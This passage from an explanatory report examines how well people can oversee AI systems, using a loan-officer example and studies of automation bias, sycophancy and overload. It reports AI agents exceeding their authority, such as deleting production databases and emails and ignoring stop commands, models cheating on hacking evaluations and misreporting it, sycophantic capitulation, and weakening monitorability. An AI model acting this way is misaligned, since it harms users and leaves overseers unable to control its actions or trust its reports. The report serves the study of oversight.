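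The second experiment, with 118 physicians, is harder to explain in this way. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its correct effectiveness rating was zero for both the "high" and the "low" patients. The physicians gave it to 78 percent of the "high" patients and 37 percent of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47. Among the "low" patients, the average physician saw about 11 who got the drug and 19 who did not, enough for at least a rough comparison.

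Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels may have been sensible at first, since the physicians knew nothing about the disease and medicine trains them to follow established classifications. That justifies their early choices better than their ratings after 60 patients. Any official-looking label might have had the same effect, whether or not it came from AI. The same researchers had already found the pattern among members of the public in an experiment that did not attribute the labels to AI, and the physicians' opinions of AI did not predict how much the labels influenced them.

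A loan officer gets even less feedback. If she follows the model and refuses a customer, nobody will find out whether that customer would have repaid.

### What the average experiment finds

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Differences are measured in units of standard deviation so that tasks with different scoring systems can be compared.

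People with AI did better than people without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. But only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of the two working alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the gap was 0.20. An organisation that only compares its staff with and without AI could therefore see a real improvement and miss that the AI would have done better alone.

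These averages cover very different tasks, including creative ones, so we cannot use them to predict how a final check would affect decisions at a particular bank. Comparing the combination with the better partner is also slightly unfair to the combination, because luck partly determines which partner scores higher.

In an earlier meta-analysis by the same team (2024), as summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people and AI working together beat either one alone when the people were better than the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Working together tended to produce gains in creating content and losses in making decisions. Given the accuracy condition, we would expect the first finding from people who rely largely on their own judgment.

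The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different subtasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Still, it makes sense, since a person with her own part of the task needs to guess less often when the machine is wrong.

The experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 result, found that most of them left out ways to help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. In studies that gave people both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the human and AI together tended to do better than either alone. Feedback alone may not be enough, since the physicians in the drug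 experiments got it after every patient.

### A correct alarm at Notre-Dame

In April 2019, the fire detection system at Notre-Dame in Paris correctly detected a fire in the attic. Chiodo and colleagues describe what followed as a failure of an endpoint action. The system sent the monitoring office a short message that read "fire" but did not specify exactly where. French fire alarms do not notify the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so someone at the cathedral had to confirm the fire first.

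The employee on duty was on his third day in the job and had no supervisor with him. He telephoned a guard, who had to make the six-minute climb to the attic. The guard went up the wrong staircase, to the attic of the sacristy, the building next door. The employee then called his manager instead of the fire brigade, but could not reach him. When the manager eventually called back, he sent the guard down and up to the cathedral's attic, where the fire was already raging. Nobody called the brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm.

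Chiodo and colleagues say the employee called his manager partly because he lacked courage. That seems harsh on someone three days into a job, who may have believed he needed permission. They also cite the vague message, the lack of training and support, and the rule against automatic calls, none of which he could have changed that evening.

The consequences of a mistake here are the reverse of those in the example of the doctor rereading clear scans. Wrongly confirming a false alarm sends the brigade on a wasted trip, while wrongly dismissing or delaying a real one lets the building burn. Even a correct check would have caused a delay, because a guard who took the right staircase would still have needed six minutes to get there.

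### Two guns at the Melbourne Cricket Ground

On 3 April 2025, two men carried guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where 82,058 people attended an Australian rules football match. Cosoleto reports in *Man jailed for bringing loaded firearm into packed MCG* that both guns were loaded. The ground used Evolv Express, a system whose sensors and AI are supposed to tell weapons from ordinary metal objects. Visitors walk through without stopping, and guards search anyone it flags.

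The scanners flagged both men. The football league's chief executive said that security staff had failed to search them thoroughly after the alert (AFL, 2025). Chiodo and colleagues add that nobody had used a metal-detecting wand on them. Police found the guns only after the men had misbehaved inside the ground and refused to leave.

The stadium's management blamed human error. *Security Breach at MCG Raises Questions About AI Screening Technology* (Robertson and Chwasta, 2025) quotes Conor Healy of IPVM, a research group that had been investigating the scanners' maker, as calling it "operator fatigue" instead. Healy put the scanners' false positive rate, the share of harmless visitors they flag, at between 5 and 60 percent depending on the sensitivity setting. He did not know which setting the stadium used, so his explanation is plausible but unproven. Neil Fergus, a security consultant,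 told the same reporters that a properly calibrated system would produce very few false positives.

The guards would have a difficult job even with a well-calibrated scanner, because guns are so rare. If 82,000 people arrive and the scanner flags the two who are armed, its false positive rate determines the number of false alarms.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Alarms that involve a gun |
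| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 410 | 1 in 206 |
| 5% | 4,100 | 1 in 2,051 |
| 60% | 49,199 | About 1 in 24,600 |

These figures are invented, but the middle row is realistic. When New York's police tried the same maker's scanners in the subway, they recorded 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, or about 4 percent, and found no firearms, according to the AI Incident Database.

If 5 percent of the crowd were flagged, searching each of them for one minute would take 68 hours of work. If the crowd arrived over two hours, 34 guards would have to search without a pause. The pace at a single gate could be even harder to sustain. The Australian Computer Society reports in *AI scanners not to blame for guns incident says MCG* that, according to the maker, a gate with two lanes can screen up to 4,000 people an hour. At that speed and the same rate of flags, the guards at the gate would have a new person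 to search every 18 seconds.

Guards under this pressure can keep the queue moving by searching less carefully, and they will almost never find out if they miss anything. In the middle row, a guard who waved every flagged visitor through would let in both guns and still be right 4,100 times out of 4,102.

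## Repeated interaction: how more involvement can weaken judgment

An officer carrying out an endpoint action gets one look at each file, just as the stadium guards got one look at each visitor. Involved interaction lets her look several times, and Chiodo and colleagues argue that it therefore has the greatest potential of the three set-ups for safety and transparency.

Suppose the bank's program stops partway through a loan application to ask whether a drop in income was temporary. The officer learns that the program was about to consider the drop, and she can explain it before it affects the score. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as breaking one large black box, a process whose workings nobody can see, into several smaller ones connected at the points where the person answers. Her answers can also bring values into the decision. If the program asks whether the customer's religion is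 relevant, she can say no. If she saw only the finished score, she might not know that religion had played any part. Chiodo and colleagues believe that involved interaction could have kept lenders from simply accepting SCHUFA's credit scores.

This is a strong argument about what the officer could do, but it depends on the program's questions reliably showing how the program works. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that AI agents can give misleading accounts of what drove their actions, so a sensible question about income may reveal little about how the program computed the score. The argument also depends on the officer's judgment being as good in the tenth exchange as in the first.

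### When further exchanges stop helping

Over-involvement begins at the point beyond which further exchanges no longer improve the result or begin to worsen it. Applying the formula for a single final check again after every exchange shows where that point might be. Accuracy levels off where the officer spoils as many answers as she corrects. With a catch rate c and a false override rate f, this happens when the share of right answers is

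p = c / (c + f).

At the rates used earlier, 30 percent and 3 percent, accuracy levels off at 91 percent. A program that starts out 80 percent accurate reaches 89 percent after five exchanges, and the next five add only about one percentage point. A program that starts at 95 percent becomes less accurate from the first exchange.

These figures assume that her rates never change. If fatigue cut her catch rate to 10 percent, further exchanges would stop raising accuracy and start lowering it towards 77 percent. Whether a long interaction helps therefore depends heavily on how it affects the person and the machine.

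### Unclear roles and cognitive surrender

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the user of an AI agent has several jobs at once. She pursues her own goal, gives permission for the agent's actions, judges whether its choices are accurate and safe, and tries to foresee their consequences. In a long exchange, people can easily lose track of who is doing which job. Suppose a program proposes a loan, a loan officer raises the amount, and the program recalculates the payments. The officer assumes the program has checked that the customer can afford them, but the developer wrote it to treat any amount an officer enters as already approved, so nobody has checked.

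The way an employer presents an AI tool may also affect how much effort people put in. In Allwork.Space's *Treating AI like a coworker may be making employees less accountable* (2026), Kropp of Boston Consulting Group argues that people put in less effort when the tool is presented as a colleague, because they feel they can shift accountability to it.

At the extreme, a person accepts an AI's answer in place of their own reasoning, without evaluating it. *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) calls this cognitive surrender and distinguishes it from cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates part of a task, such as navigation, but keeps thinking about the rest.

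In their first experiment, 359 people worked on seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. For each problem, the researchers randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the problems. Those with access to it solved 71 percent when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 percent when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on about half of the problems, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 80 percent of the time. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale).

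The 80 percent figure overstates how much the chatbot changed people's minds. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by intuition, so some participants would have made the same mistakes alone. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. Right and wrong advice were about equally common, and people with the chatbot still solved about 51 percent of the problems overall, slightly more than people without it.

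In a third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of the participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent among the others. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they solved only 45.5 percent of the problems when the chatbot was set to give wrong answers, compared with 64.2 percent without it.

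Advice can also discourage people from admitting that they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for accuracy. The study used questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the effect may differ with a more reliable AI. It could still do harm at the bank, because an officer who doesn't admit she is unsure may not telephone the customer.

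The kind of help an AI system gives may affect how people come to rely on it. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared a chatbot that gave instructions, one that gave answers, and one that gave both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola writes that direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and that people who had come to rely on the system were less able to detect even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. The 2026 article supports the direction of the effect but gives no figures for its size. Qian and Wexler (2024) also found that people relied more on a conversational AI as a task went on, although novices did better with it on some questions.

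### Small biases that grow

The best-documented case of bias growing through repeated contact began with a bias in people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed groups of twelve faces to 50 people, each group for half a second, and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

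Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65 percent of the time. The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When people's answers follow no clear pattern, a network can easily improve its predictions by always leaning towards the more common answer. In a check on this explanation, a network trained on accurate labels with a 3-point bias reproduced that bias, while one trained on random labels with the same bias answered "more sad" every time.

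A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets of faces. For each set they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. When the network disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. More worryingly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted, from "more sad" 51 percent of the time in the first block to 61 percent in the last. Another group saw answers from people instead of the network, and their first answers did not shift in this way.

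Part of the difference came from how the answers were labeled. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the network's answers came from a person, the bias still grew, but only to 55 percent. It grew to about the same level when the researchers labeled human answers "AI".

The same could happen at a bank that retrains its model on its officers' decisions. If the officers were slightly reluctant to lend to the self-employed, the model could develop a stronger bias, and the officers who work with it could then become more reluctant themselves. The experiment ran this loop only once, so it does not show how far the bias would grow over repeated rounds.

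The network also gave only one answer for each set of faces, and participants had only one chance to respond. In this report's terms, they performed 300 endpoint actions, not one long involved interaction. The bias built up across cases, so a bank would not prevent it by limiting each file to one exchange.

In one experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn and always gave their own estimate first. After working with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6. Working with an algorithm that was always right improved their judgment, reducing their average error from 15 points to 13.5. In follow-up studies where people worked with only one of these two algorithms, both effects were larger and kept growing.

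People using the accurate algorithm in effect saw the right answer after every attempt, so its output worked as good feedback, while the biased algorithm's output worked as bad feedback. People could not easily tell which they were getting. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, though the two effects were about equally large.

### Machines that agree too readily

Unlike the algorithms in those experiments, which gave the same answers whatever the participants thought, a chatbot can adapt its answers to its user. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

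Agreement can mislead people even when everything the chatbot writes is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine a perfectly rational person who has seen some evidence, d₀, and tells a chatbot their best guess, h\*. If the chatbot replies with new evidence, d₁, drawn fairly from the world, the person's beliefs will move towards the truth over many exchanges. But suppose it picks evidence that fits h\*, and the person doesn't realise this. Averaged over all the guesses such a person might have made,

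expected p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

When people receive evidence chosen to support their guesses, each becomes more confident, but the average belief in each hypothesis stays the same, so the group gets no closer to the truth. For example, an officer who suspects fraud and asks the program for supporting signs may get a list of real cash withdrawals and late-night transfers, though many honest customers' files would yield a similar list.

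Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot gave them more examples. If someone guessed "increases by 2", 8-10-12 would fit the guess, while 2-8-14 would show that it was too narrow.

Among people whose chatbot had no special instructions about examples, 5.9 percent found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. When the chatbot gave random even numbers as examples, whatever the person guessed, 29.5 percent found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, which may have affected the confidence comparison. Both groups had the same number of rounds, so the difference came from how the chatbot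 chose its examples.

A long conversation can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI system play a stubborn, mistaken user and argue with other models for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 conversations began with questions that assumed something false, and another with questions that assumed a stereotype. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model either failed to give the correct position at the start or ended up asserting the false claim or stereotype as a general truth.

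| Model | False claim, by turn 5 | False claim, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

These percentages can only rise, because each conversation ended as soon as the model gave in, so the important result is how much they rose. The simulated user never accepted a correction and had to produce a new argument every turn, which few loan officers would do. But the experiment gives an officer good reason not to treat the model's eventual agreement as confirmation. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's written reasoning as it gave in, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the cases they analysed.

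Past conversations can also make a model more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students, then asked several models for personal advice with and without information about these users. A stored user profile increased excessive agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. The content of the memory also matters. In one memory system that *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 24.8 percent when the assistant had earlier supported the user's mistake and 15.7 percent when it had pushed back.

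It is less clear how much harm agreement does in everyday work. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot over eight rounds, and those who talked to an agreeable one became less willing to repair the relationship. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found weaker effects in two studies, in which 200 people discussed policy questions and 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Each person used one of four versions of a chatbot, ranging from one that put accuracy first to one that put agreement first. The version made no detectable difference to how often people changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. With only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed modest effects.

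In tests where a simulated user pressed the chatbot to accept a wrong answer, the version that put accuracy first remained truthful 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary chatbot. But participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than every other version. If a bank chose its program by asking officers which one they liked, it would probably not choose the one most likely to correct them.

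### Mental overload

Even an agent that never flatters its user takes effort to supervise. Mitchell and colleagues note that a person following an agent's work has to keep its goals, plan, current state and earlier actions in mind while new material keeps arriving. This differs from approval fatigue because an overloaded reviewer may read everything and still be unable to understand how it fits together.

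*'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Workers whose use of AI required close oversight, such as reading and interpreting a model's text, reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. People reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools, but much lower productivity with four or more.

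Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 percent of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. One finance director described going back and forth with AI to reframe ideas and organise material, and ending up unable to tell whether the result made sense. This is a clear case of over-involvement, because by then the director could no longer judge whether another exchange would help.

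The survey cannot show that supervision caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may both use more AI tools and be more tired. Fatigue was lower where managers provided training and support, and using AI for repetitive tasks could reduce it. Hours spent with AI are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Why the number of checks misleads

A bank might accept some fatigue if ten exchanges meant ten chances to catch an error. Suppose the officer has a 30 percent chance of noticing an error at each exchange, independent of the others. The probability that she misses it all ten times is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so she catches about 97 percent of errors.

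Suppose the model misreads a customer's parental leave as unemployment, and the officer believes it. She then goes through ten points with the program, including the loan's amount, term and security. All ten exchanges rest on the same mistake, so if she misses it in the first, she will probably miss it in the rest. If she misses the same errors in every exchange, ten checks catch no more than one.

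An average catch rate of 30 percent is compatible with very different results:

| What lies behind the 30 percent | Errors caught in ten checks |
| --- | --- |
| She has an independent 30 percent chance at every check | 97% |
| She never notices half of the errors, and has a 60 percent chance at every check of noticing the others | 50% |
| She always notices 30 percent of the errors and never notices the rest | 30% |

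Real checks usually fall in between. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, reports that people inspecting software alone find 40 to 60 percent of its errors, while groups find 70 to 80 percent. Two independent inspectors who each found half of the errors would together find 75 percent, and five would find 97 percent. If the groups had more than two or three members, those members must have missed many of the same errors.

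False overrides can also add up. If one objection stops a loan, and the officer objects to a sound loan 3 percent of the time at each of ten independent checks, she will stop 26 percent of sound loans.

Interaction may also be frequent but trivial. Chiodo and colleagues warn that people can mistake the quantity of interaction for its quality. Suppose the program asks the officer to choose the letter's greeting, tone, layout and closing line, but decides on the loan by itself. Her answers change the text, so each question is a real query if the output is the letter, but not if the output is the decision. A log would look like a record of long, attentive collaboration, even though the customer would get the same refusal whatever she answered. An auditor therefore has to decide which output matters before counting the queries.

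One check from a different source can catch more errors than nine further exchanges with the same program. If the officer telephones the customer's employer, and the call also has only a 30 percent chance of revealing an error, the two independent checks together catch 51 percent of errors.

### Involvement or its arrangement

Several experiments kept the amount of interaction the same but changed something else, and the results differed greatly. People were five times as likely to find a rule when they saw random examples as when they saw the ordinary chatbot's examples. Working with an accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates, while working with a biased one distorted them. Payment and feedback doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. These differences suggest that interaction itself is not what weakens judgment.

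Closer collaboration can also help people while it lasts. In an experiment described by MIT Media Lab, talking with a chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, often by correcting a mistaken judgment. This gain in assisted performance does not show that people became better at working alone or kept the skills they already had.

The evidence is therefore mainly about problems with particular arrangements, such as a machine that selects evidence to fit the user's view, or one whose errors nobody points out to the user. But involvement itself also has drawbacks. Each further exchange takes time and attention and gives the user another chance to spoil a sound answer, and long exchanges make it harder to establish who caused a mistake.

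The experiments provide less evidence about how many exchanges are best, because they mostly varied what the machine told people. Only SPINE measured the effect of longer conversations, and it used a machine in place of the human user. To find out how many exchanges are too many at a bank, researchers would have to give similar officers one, three or ten exchanges on the same files and compare their decisions.

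## Why a person cannot always take back control

However many exchanges the loan officer has with the program, her last resort is to take the decision away from it. When a bank calls her "in control", it usually means that she could do this if something went badly wrong. Whether she could depends on what she is able to do at that moment.

### Three senses of "cannot"

The system may be set up so that the person has no option that changes the outcome. For example, an officer who can only hold back letters cannot approve a customer the model wrongly refused, no matter how much skill or time she has.

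In other cases the option to take back control exists, but the person lacks the time, information or authority to use it. She may have an hour in which she can rewrite any letter, but 300 letters to get through. The screen may leave out the fact that would have made her object, or her manager may allow only himself to make changes.

Finally, she may have everything she needs except attention or skill. The mistyped age is on the screen and she has five minutes for the file, but she is thinking about something else or has never learned how the model uses age.

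One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine a rested expert in the officer's place, and then the officer herself with more time, facts or authority.

| Why she cannot | Would a rested expert do better? | Would more time, facts or authority help her? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No option changes the outcome | No | No |
| The option is out of reach | No | Yes |
| She lacks attention or skill | Yes | Not by itself |

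Lack of time and lack of expertise can overlap as causes. An expert may spot in ten seconds an error that takes a novice two minutes, so forty seconds per file is enough for the expert but not for the novice.

Wang and colleagues open their study of 695 incidents with three cases in which people had very different options. In 2023, a journalist spent two hours trying to get Microsoft's Bing chatbot to stop declaring its love for him, but he could have closed the window at any time. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's live production database, and he learned of it afterwards. That same year, Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent, so they had no way to stop it. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how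 an organisation deploys an agent, as well as on its model.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that a person cannot always take back control rests on three premises.

1. A person has protective control over an outcome only if she meets all four conditions of effective oversight (understanding, self-control, power to intervene and fitting intentions) at a moment when acting could still change that outcome.
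2. Each condition can fail at that moment, often through no fault of hers.
3. Her presence does not prevent these failures.

It follows that a person's presence does not guarantee control.

The word "protective" matters in the first premise because control alone requires only the first three conditions. An officer who takes bribes, for example, may have complete control over who gets a loan. The fourth condition is included because giving a dishonest person more power would defeat the purpose of putting a person in the loop.

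The phrase "at a moment when acting could still change that outcome" is just as important. An officer who understood the file only on Monday and had the power to change it only on Tuesday never had control of it. Certificates, job descriptions and training records show what she can do in general, but not what she can do at 4:40 p.m. when a letter is about to go out.

The second premise is easiest to defend for understanding and power, since she designed neither the screen nor the button. Self-control can also fail without blame, as it did for Mackworth's volunteers, who tried hard and still missed the pointer's skips. Bad intentions are harder to excuse, although the bank sets any bonus scheme that rewards approvals. The argument holds even if not all four can fail without blame, because lacking any one is enough to remove protective control.

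An officer like this cannot always take back control, but she can most of the time. Suppose each of the four conditions holds in 95 percent of critical moments. All four then hold together 81 percent of the time if their failures are independent, 95 percent if they always fail together, and 80 percent if no two ever fail together. A bank would be foolish to remove her because she sometimes cannot take back control, or to treat her as a guarantee that someone always can.

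Chiodo and colleagues model the system as an oracle machine, which, if anything, makes control easier than it is in practice. In an oracle machine, the program waits at every query, the answer arrives instantly, and the program halts as soon as it reads the emergency stop symbol. Real software may not wait, people take time to answer, and a stop command may go unread. The argument depends on these facts about engineering, staffing and human attention, which differ from one set-up to the next, and not on a theorem that control is impossible.

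The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The argument here is compatible with that principle as a goal for nations, but it implies that assigning a person to oversee every system will not be enough to achieve it.

### When the action is over before anyone can respond

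To prevent lasting harm, a person has to get through three steps in time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is permanent.

In the Uber crash, the alert gave the operator a fifth of a second to react. A software agent can give its user a few seconds of warning, or none.

In April 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single command to the cloud provider, Railway, and that the outage lasted 30 hours.

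Nine seconds might be long enough for an engineer to react if she is already watching the right line of text, but her chances of preventing the damage would be lower than that figure suggests. The agent needed only one command, and once Railway's system had accepted it, stopping the agent would probably have changed nothing. The engineer would have had to step in before the agent sent the command, when there was no damage to notice.

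She would also have needed to know that the agent could do such a thing. In The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the founder says the agent came across mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that the company had not realised was so powerful. The Verge warns that some of these details come from the chatbot's own report. It also notes that the data eventually turned out to be recoverable, so the irreversible harm was the outage.

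Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she told it to. It had done this well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when she connected it to her main inbox, it started deleting emails without her approval. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* reports that it kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone. She wrote that she had to run to her computer.

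Yue understood what was happening, wanted to stop it and knew how, but nothing she could do from her phone worked. She regained control only by reaching the machine on which the agent was running. TechBriefly (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete emails. According to Yue's explanation, also in the database, the agent lost her instruction to ask first during context compaction, when the software condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue working on it. The instruction was a sentence in that conversation, and nothing else enforced it.

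In a third case, from late 2025, a developer asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a project's cache, a store of temporary files. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the tool wiped an entire partition of the hard drive. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reports that the tool was in "Turbo mode", misread the request and deleted the files permanently. It then apologised and suggested recovery software.

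By the time the developer could see what was happening, he could do nothing about it. But if he had chosen Turbo mode himself, he had given up his chance to intervene earlier. People often lose control this way, by making a reasonable choice about convenience long before the emergency. Whether that is the user's fault depends partly on what the software showed him about the mode.

These three incidents establish that agents sometimes do this, so a person cannot always take back control. They are too few to show how often it happens, and all three accounts come mainly from the people affected.

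### More requests than people can read

Even when each action waits for approval, there may be too many of them. The number of people a company needs is

reviewers = requests per hour × minutes per review / 60.

If a bank's program produces 120 files an hour and a proper review takes five minutes, the bank needs ten officers working at once. If it has four, each file gets two minutes, but the bank can still call this "human review of every decision."

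The formula gives a minimum. It assumes that files arrive evenly and that officers never take a break, so with exactly ten officers, the backlog from one busy hour would never clear. It also assumes that any officer can review any file, but usually only a few people are qualified to review difficult work. Amazon has reportedly told its junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The rule puts a more experienced reviewer in the loop, but AI may increase the number of changes without increasing the number of senior engineers.

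The amount of work to review is growing quickly at AI companies. Inc. Russia (2026) describes a letter to the British prime minister from the leaders of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. According to the letter, the average OpenAI researcher now manages agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of human work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. To check all of it in one working day, the researcher would have to review the work nearly six times as fast as a person could do it, and would have no time for anything else.

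Checking work is often much quicker than doing it, and a person can skip experiments that failed. The figures also rely largely on the companies' own estimates. AISI is concerned about what happens if agents produce more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems missed could affect the next generation of models.

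The formula can also apply to war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), a Newsweek article, reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about 42 an hour, during the US-Israeli war on Iran.

| Minutes spent reviewing each target | Reviewers needed at any one time |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 60 | 42 |
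| 240 | 167 |

A large military could find 42 reviewers, or even 167, so the pace alone does not prove that nobody examined the targets properly, but it is a reason to ask how long each review took. As the Straits Times column points out, a system that leaves the final decision to people can still vastly increase the number of targets they are given. The column argues that when the time from finding a target to striking it shrinks from hours to minutes or seconds, it becomes doubtful how much control people can have.

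One of the strikes in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role in it is disputed. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

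The three causes officials have suggested would need different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer using the same records could have spent an hour on the target and still approved it. If somebody gave a warning and others ignored it, the person who had the information lacked the authority to stop the strike. Over-reliance on AI would be a failure of attention or judgment, though haste could have contributed. Amodei's statement that a human makes the final decision could be true in all three cases.

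### What the person cannot see

A person who has time for only one file still needs to know what the machine has done. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) treats monitorability as a precondition for stepping in when something goes wrong.

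Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report AISI's tests of frontier models before release. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One such property is that models tend to write out their reasoning, which an overseer can read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

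The monitor in this research is often another AI model that reads an agent's actions and reasoning. The results still matter for people because an engineer who oversees hundreds of agents may look only at what an automatic monitor has flagged. If the monitor misses something, she never learns that there was a decision to make.

Asking an agent what it did is an unreliable way to find out. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes an AISI study in which five leading models each attempted hacking challenges 475 times. All five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or getting around network restrictions. When AISI asked about the cheating, less than half of the models' answers both described it and called it wrong. Some models had written almost no reasoning at the step where they cheated, while others had considered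 whether the action was cheating and then done it anyway.

AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, and more capable models did not cheat more often than weaker ones. Agents also sometimes report their own mistakes accurately. Replit's agent told the founder that it had deleted his database without permission during a freeze on changes. He then knew what to repair, but the report came too late to prevent the deletion.

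Often the records exist, but no one could make sense of them in time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's plans, tool choices and messages are spread across components that can change or disappear, so even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a particular tool, may be impractical to answer. Developers cope by assuming that an agent will follow the plan it has shown them, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are reasonable when time is short, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss an error.

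### Permission to object

An officer may see an error, have time to correct it and still let it through because objecting would put her too far behind on her other files. Suppose she has a target of 80 files in an eight-hour day, or six minutes for each. Investigating a suspicious file properly takes 45 minutes, as long as seven or eight ordinary ones. If she investigates two, she has to rush the rest to reach her target.

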